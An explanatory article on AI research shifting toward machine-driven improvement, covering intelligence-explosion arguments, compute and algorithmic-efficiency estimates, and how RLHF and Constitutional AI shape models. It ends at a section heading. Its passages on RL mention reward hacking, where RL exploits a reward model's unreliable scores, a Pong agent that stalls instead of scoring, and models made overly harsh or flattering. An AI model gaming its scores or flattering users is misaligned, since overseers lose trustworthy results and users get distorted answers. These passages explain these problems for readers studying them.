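# From human-directed to machine-driven improvement in AI development

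## What is machine-driven improvement in AI development?

Machine-driven improvement in AI development is progress in artificial intelligence that comes from work done by AI systems rather than people. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. They invented the methods, gathered the data, bought the computers and chose what to try next. At some leading companies, AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, mostly towards goals that people set. If better AI does better research, each generation could help build the next, a possibility the British statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. People still disagree about whether this would make progress speed up by itself.

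### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each is a neural network, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output by applying a fixed pattern of arithmetic to the input and a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, which are called weights.

People first choose the architecture, which is the pattern of arithmetic the model performs. Nearly all frontier models use some version of the Transformer, a design from 2017. Within that design, researchers decide how large to make the network and how text flows through it, usually by training small versions and extrapolating to the size that fits the budget executives have set.

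Teams also prepare the training data. They collect web pages, books and computer code, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind to use. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes companies already using language models at massive scale to filter training data, a judgement that people once had to make.

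In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of text, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of words, this produces a model with broad knowledge. People choose the mix of data, the size of the run and the optimiser's settings, and engineers watch the run for weeks in case it goes wrong, but no person decides what the model learns from any given page.

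Post-training covers every change to the weights after pretraining. Engineers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People choose the tasks and build or approve the graders, which are programs or models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes capability gains as coming increasingly from post-training, according to Heise's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*.

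The last step is testing. Staff run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and check the model for dangerous abilities. Company leaders then decide whether to release it, and the weaknesses testers found go on the list of things to fix in the next model.

In practice, the jobs and stages of development overlap. Toner and colleagues roughly divide the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, and research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and build simulated environments. But Piskala (2026), working from public job descriptions, finds the two roles so mixed at leading labs that he treats them as a continuum. The overlap between stages is one reason to look at research by phase instead.

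### One improvement, six phases

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research and development down into tasks. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by the tasks they involve. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague to show what AI has taken over, so Epoch listed more than sixty tasks that people at frontier companies do and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by training stage but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would recur in every stage.

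In a hypothetical example of the phases, a researcher suspects that the model learns nothing from many pages in the pretraining data because it could already predict them almost perfectly.

Her team first has to decide whether to test the idea, because nine others need the same chips. The team lead gives it two weeks of compute. The researcher designs a test in which a small model will score every page for predictability and a filter will remove the most predictable tenth. The team will then train two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. An engineer builds the filter and loses four days to a bug that removes most of the Portuguese text. On the third night of training, a chip fails and someone gets up to restart the job. When the researcher analyses the results, she finds that the model trained on the filtered data reached the other's score with 10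 per cent less compute. She doesn't quite believe it, so she repeats the comparison from different random starting weights, and the saving shrinks to 8 per cent. She reports this in a memo, and the head of pretraining adopts the filter for the next large run.

Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a given level of capability takes, has now risen by about 9 per cent (1 divided by 0.92). The project took five weeks, though the idea took only an afternoon. That imbalance is realistic. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation took most of the time.

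In the machine-driven version, the researcher gives the same problem to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives the state of its files and programs, takes an action, receives the result, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the job. The researcher asks the agents to cut the compute needed to reach a certain score without lowering the scores on a list of other tests, and she sets a budget. The agents propose forty filters, write the code for all of them, launch small runs, stop the hopeless ones, restart after the chip failure, repeat the best three from new starting weights, and write the memo. Her predictability filter is among the forty and comes sixth. The winner's result looks too good, so she asks for one more check. The check shows that this filter had let some of the test questions into the training data, so she approves the runner-up, after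 four days of work in total.

Agents did nearly all of the building and running here, and much of the design. A person chose the problem, set the measure of success and caught a false result. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Building the filters would rate a 4, since the agents completed the job from a high-level request under supervision. Deciding what to work on would rate far lower.

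The invented case is close to what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In its account, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and the large remaining gap is in choosing goals. Epoch cautions, about any list of this kind, that future AI systems may improve AI in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, agents may not need memos.

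### Four things that are easy to confuse

A headline about "self-improving AI" may refer to a model that learns from its own attempts, AI that helps human researchers, AI that does research without people, or progress that accelerates by itself. Each of these can happen without the one listed after it.

A chess program that plays millions of games against itself gets much better at chess but doesn't advance anyone's research. Much the same can be true of a language model that practises on mathematics problems with known answers. The model improves, but people wrote the training procedure and chose the problems, and the procedure is no better at the end of the run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, make this distinction between a better product and a better improver, meaning the procedure that proposes changes. A loop can keep producing useful gains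 even if its improver never changes.

AI can speed up research without any model learning from its own attempts, as a coding assistant with frozen weights does. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. Their workshop set out to explore a wider disagreement about what such use amounts to. Some observers see the early stages of a feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. This kind of help clearly does not amount to research without people. Yang, an AI researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026), says that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that the models are not yet good enough at judging their own results. In the example, the researcher both chose what to improve and judged the results.

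Even if agents could do those jobs too, a company might still keep its researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatability, where AI can match human researchers at equal cost, from automation, which slow adoption or regulation might delay for years. Even complete automation need not accelerate research. If agents replaced a hundred researchers and worked at the same pace, research would be fully automated but no faster. If they worked at ten times the pace, progress would speed up once. For it to keep speeding up, each gain would have to make the agents better at research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

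Cunningham and colleagues call that last condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Progress that speeds up only because a company keeps buying more chips does not qualify. People can still be involved, since a fixed number of researchers, each directing increasingly capable agents, could in principle meet the condition. Anthropic describes a possible future in which humans keep setting directions while efficiency gains compound.

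### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The idea that these steps follow from one another goes back to Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At much greater expense, engineers could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

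The famous version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working in very close partnership, much as they do at AI companies in 2026.

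Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on an assumption he left unstated. A machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation might yield 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series would design a better one, as Good supposed, but the compounded gains would never exceed about 21 per cent.

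The data filter has the same problem in miniature. Once it has removed the useless pages, the next filter has fewer to find.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, thinks diminishing returns are more likely. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites work showing that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is good evidence that improving hardware alone runs into diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about Good's case, because people did the designing throughout those fifty years, and their number and skill did not rise with the transistor count.

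Chalmers also noted that the argument works with weaker assumptions than Good's. Proportionality has to hold only for enough steps to reach a machine far beyond human ability. It could apply to programming ability instead of general intelligence, if better programmers could build still better programmers. Other abilities would then rise only as far as they correlate with it, so an explosion in programming ability might leave many of them unchanged.

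The answer therefore depends on a quantity that Good's reasoning cannot establish. Cunningham and colleagues turn it into a question that researchers could answer by measurement, which is roughly whether a 1 per cent improvement in methods makes new improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for most of the things above. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase in the 2000s, meant improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) means an AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one in turn. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it more broadly, requiring only that AI facilitate its own research and development, and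 treats full autonomy as the more explosive case. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now apply it more loosely, to loops that rewrite an agent's prompts, tools or memory while the model itself stays unchanged.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, but by October of that year Chen, Zhu and Zheng had found 90 studies that described their own systems as doing it. Both claims can be right under their own definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of agents, people, automatic graders and computers, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It is therefore misleading to picture only a single program rewriting its own code.

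From here on, the terms have these meanings:

- Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, from partial help to the whole process. It is "full" only when AI systems drive all of it, including the choice of what to work on.
- Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a gain in an AI system makes it better at producing the next gain. People may still take part. Where an author requires full automation, the text says so.
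- Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.
- An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI's own research. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter mathematical sense, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

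## How much of past progress came from human choices about architecture, data and compute?

Until recently, people made nearly every choice behind AI progress. But some choices mattered far more than others, and a handful may account for most of the gains. Researchers who try to work out which ones usually begin by dividing progress into growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and growth in algorithmic efficiency.

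### Compute, efficiency and the leftover

Effective compute is the amount of compute used multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose last year's best model took 100 units of compute to train and this year's took 400. Researchers estimate, from how scores rise with compute, that last year's methods would have needed 1,200 units to match the new model. Compute has then grown 4 times, efficiency 3 times (1,200 divided by 400) and effective compute 12 times. A second year at that pace would bring the total growth in effective compute to 144 times. Because this growth multiplies, a logarithmic scale is the natural way to divide it up, and on that scale compute supplied 56 per cent of the first year's gain and efficiency 44 per cent.

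Nobody observed that 3 directly. The researchers counted the compute, tested the model and attributed to efficiency any improvement that compute did not explain. This remainder, which statisticians call a residual, includes the effects of better architectures and better data, but also of developers tuning models to the tests, and any error in the compute figures, which for closed models are mostly outsiders' guesses.

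The measure also works poorly for entirely new abilities. In an early use of it, Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They thought this figure might greatly understate progress. When no earlier method could do something with any realistic amount of compute, the calculated saving is so large that it means little.

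Compute is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Companies ran more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs rose about 3.5 times a year, while the performance a dollar buys has lately risen about 1.5 times a year. Those two figures multiply to roughly 5, which suggests that around three-quarters of the growth in compute, again on a logarithmic scale, came from executives deciding to spend more. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

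### How fast has efficiency grown?

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting the same bodies of text, and adapted a known formula for a model's loss, which is its prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the error no model could remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To capture progress, the formula counts N and D for more each year, as if newer models had more weights and training text than they really did. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year.

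Later studies used other methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) used the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew lines through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. Anson Ho, a lead author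 of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a best guess for all of training.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | Cost of running open models |
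| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | – | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, where reinforcement learning has recently brought large gains. MIRI's figure is about catching up with a level someone has already reached, which developers can do with little compute through distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for 3 per cent of the compute. The usual accounts omit the compute used to train the teacher. A company at the frontier has no better model to copy, so its efficiency probably rises more slowly.

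Thin data accounts for much of the rest. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho excludes cases like this, but many of the lines in such studies are based on only a few models. The statistical approach in the 2024 study has a different weakness, because it assumes that every lab had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill later argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and his colleagues estimated, and Ho accepts this argument.

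For pretraining, a figure near 3 times a year still looks reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The figure of 10 for all of training is much less certain, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next. The difference matters because, with compute growing 5 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year with the first figure and 50 times with the second.

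### The Transformer and the importance of scale

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, often of a type called the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer lets each word draw directly on every earlier word. In training it also processes the whole passage at once, which suits chips built to do thousands of calculations in parallel. Ho and colleagues estimated that this change improved models as much as multiplying compute by 7.2 (range 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

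That leaves much of the gain unexplained, because their yearly rate implies an improvement of about 22,000 times over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the rest by ablation, removing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested optimisers, learning-rate schedules, activation functions, normalisation and methods of representing word order. None of these halved the compute by itself. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7.

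In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Transformers with and without the main refinements made since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate, so those refinements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

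A gain that grows with scale makes the residual hard to interpret. For example, a design might save a factor of 2 in a small model, 4 in one with ten times the compute, and 8 in one with a hundred times. A company that used this design and scaled up tenfold each year would see its measured efficiency double annually, even if it had no new ideas. Measured efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues examined a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each word. Their measured efficiency rose 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but did not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer because that advantage stayed at a factor of 2.

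Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, their results give a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data another 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two therefore make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But Ho points out that the team trained its LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times that, so a small error in the measured slope would change the 352 considerably. The study also ran no experiments on data and stops before reinforcement learning became important. The finding that the Transformer's lead grows with scale seems much safer than the exact size of that lead.

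### How Chinchilla corrected a ratio

The factor of 3.7 came from changing how training compute was split between model size and text, without a new architecture or more compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. With the same compute, a company can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. The field followed that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

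Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion weights. To find the best size for a given compute budget, they tracked models of fixed size as they were trained on more text, varied the size at a fixed budget to find the lowest loss, and fitted the formula for L above, which comes from this work. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that size and data should grow about equally, so ten times the compute should mean roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

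"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" argues that the choice of learning-rate schedule contributed to the Kaplan team's mistaken conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The schedule controls how large each adjustment to the weights is, and Kaplan's team had used the same one for every model regardless of how long it trained. Readings taken partway through a long schedule made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length.

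Then they tested the new rule on a full-sized model, Chinchilla. It had a quarter of Gopher's weights and about the same compute budget, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion weights across a wide range of tasks, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) notes that other teams have confirmed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, although the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text.

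Companies now deliberately break the rule by training small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a small model costs less each time someone uses it. The rule minimises the cost of training, but with many millions of users, the cost of running the model matters more.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

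Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models made better use of text or had better text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks it was mainly the text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points out that Qwen3 performs vastly better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. The main difference, in his view, is the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers used huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions close to what the benchmarks test. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems with worked answers. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell such data, at around $1 billion each.

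He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment in 2026 and reported it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The curators of the 2025 text had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

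Those two savings overlap. Multiplied together, they would give 44 times, but the newest recipe on the newest data improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a later collection rich in patents, code and scientific papers, did worse than the Reddit-based text, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

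This is good support for Millidge's claim, within limits. Patel and Han tested only small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data and so benefit most from careful filtering. Any recipe whose advantage grows with scale will also look weak at that size. They did not test expert-written or synthetic data, which much of Millidge's argument depends on. Their result does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after the Transformer had arrived, and both teams find that changes to the model since then have brought modest savings. Together, the two studies suggest that the larger gains came from architecture until about 2018 and probably from data afterwards, at least in pretraining.

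### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had for seventy years made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook those programs. The lesson was bitter because researchers had found the losing approach the most satisfying. In chess, researchers had tried to encode what strong players know, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

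The measurements mostly support his view. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in text prediction to scaling (larger models and more data), depending on which models they compare. The share was about 59 per cent between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and about 93 per cent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

Human ideas continued to matter. Search and learning are human ideas too, and Sutton objected only to ideas that stop helping once computers get faster. The Transformer has very little knowledge of grammar or meaning built in, and its benefits grow with compute. If the factor of 352 is right, a company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about four more years to catch up, with compute growing at its historical rate of roughly 4 times a year.

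Efficiency figures may understate how much the work on models contributed. Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for data, and researchers have spent years removing these obstacles. Efficiency figures miss most of this work because they compare only runs that finished.

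Expert-written data fits Sutton's lesson less well. Millidge compares it to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules. Specialists now write examples for a model to learn from. This method is general, but people are again supplying knowledge field by field. If Sutton is right, an approach that needs more compute and fewer experts should eventually replace much of this data.

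### Where the research compute goes

Finding out which ideas still work at large scale takes a great deal of compute. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab has to test promising ideas repeatedly at increasing sizes before using them in a large run.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only around 10 per cent, roughly $500 million, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The total comes from investor documents that reporters had seen, and it includes a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Epoch calculated the cost of the final runs by combining estimates of cluster sizes, training times and rental prices.

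Two Chinese companies later gave a firmer basis for comparison when they disclosed their compute spending before listing on the stock market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final runs at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research compute in the period studied, and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, which spent $141 million. The remainder in all three companies went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single video model.

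These shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, the size of a final run has become a poor guide to the effort behind a model. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

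This spending also makes compute and efficiency harder to separate, because experiments use compute to improve efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues even treat efficiency as the result of experimental compute alone, in which case a shortage of that compute would slow progress. A newer use of research compute is running coding models for a lab's own work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. The size of that share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it for any lab.

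## How does reinforcement learning improve a model?

Most of the efficiency estimates above cover pretraining, which leaves a model that can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably give good answers. On the web, a question may be followed by an excellent answer, a wrong one or another question, and pretraining teaches the model to predict all of them. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes which of these the model produces. It can also train a model to solve problems it rarely solved before.

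### Attempt, score, update

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by having the model attempt a task several times and a grader score each attempt. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The adjusted model attempts the next tasks, and the loop repeats thousands of times.

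Fine-tuning on examples also makes certain tokens more likely, but those tokens come from answers that a person or another model wrote. The model learns to imitate those answers and does not learn from its own mistakes.

Imitation requires someone who can produce a good answer, whereas RL requires only a way to recognise one. RL therefore helps with tasks people can judge but not do, and with tasks where human solutions leave out useful steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, argues that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking a model would need to learn. It adds that copying human examples limits a model's performance to the level of those examples.

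Reinforcement learning (RL) can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to make more likely. A score also carries much less information than an example, because it is one number for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, while an example supplies the right token at every step. For these reasons, RL follows pretraining and, usually, some fine-tuning.

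### Scores from human preferences

For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for a good attempt, and asking a person to score every attempt would take far too long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second network to predict what people would prefer and used its predictions as the score. Researchers now call this kind of network a reward model.

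The team trained simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. The reward model assigned the clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, and turned these into the probability that a person would prefer the first:

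P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the first clip's reward is higher by 1, the reward model gives a 73 per cent probability that the person will choose it. Training minimised a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave the clip the person chose. If the person chose the first clip, the loss would be 0.31. If they chose the second, it would be 1.31, and training would move the two rewards closer together.

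With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' real scoring formulas. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons per game, the programs had improved substantially at most games but often fell short of ordinary RL, and they never beat the first level of Qbert. The most useful result came from a task with no scoring formula, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

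People had to keep judging while the robots and programs learned. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model had no data on situations that arose later. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies were very long.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6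 billion weights to give any answer a single number, with the same kind of loss as before. The team then ran RL on about 31,000 customer prompts, with only the reward model scoring the answers.

For an answer y to a prompt x, RL maximised

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Suppose an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores about 0.3 higher than the alternatives.

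Without the penalty, RL would push the model towards text unlike anything the contractors had ranked. The reward model's scores are unreliable on such text, so a bad answer can get a high score, which is a form of reward hacking. RL also made the model worse on several standard language benchmarks, and the team reduced this by mixing in some pretraining updates.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion, although the smaller model did not know more. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to follow instructions. When the team put a few examples of good behaviour in GPT-3's prompt, the largest InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 per cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seems here to have mainly made existing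 abilities much easier to use, rather than adding new ones.

The scores were also noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors who were not in their training data about 70 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

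### Scores from written principles

Human labels are expensive, and a company may have to collect them again if it changes what it wants from the model. It is also hard to tell what tens of thousands of separate labels, taken together, train a model to do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried replacing human judgements of harmfulness with those of a model guided by 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution.

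The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The new reply advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model made four such revisions per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revised replies. This shortened the RL that followed because the model already gave mostly acceptable answers.

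For the RL stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A second model then received a multiple-choice question about which answer better fitted a principle, such as which one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to options A and B became the label, so a close call could count as 60–40 instead of a clear win. The team combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons produced this way with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

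When crowdworkers compared the finished models, they judged the new one less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured the new method. The human labels came from a period when crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do this kind of labelling, but weaker evidence that it does it better than people. It also illustrates the practical advantage of principles, which is that a company can change them by editing a sentence.

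Too much training against these scores made some models overly harsh, or led them to tell users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

People still made all the helpfulness comparisons and wrote the principles and 42,496 of the provocative prompts. A model wrote the other 140,335 prompts.

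### Scores from automatic checks

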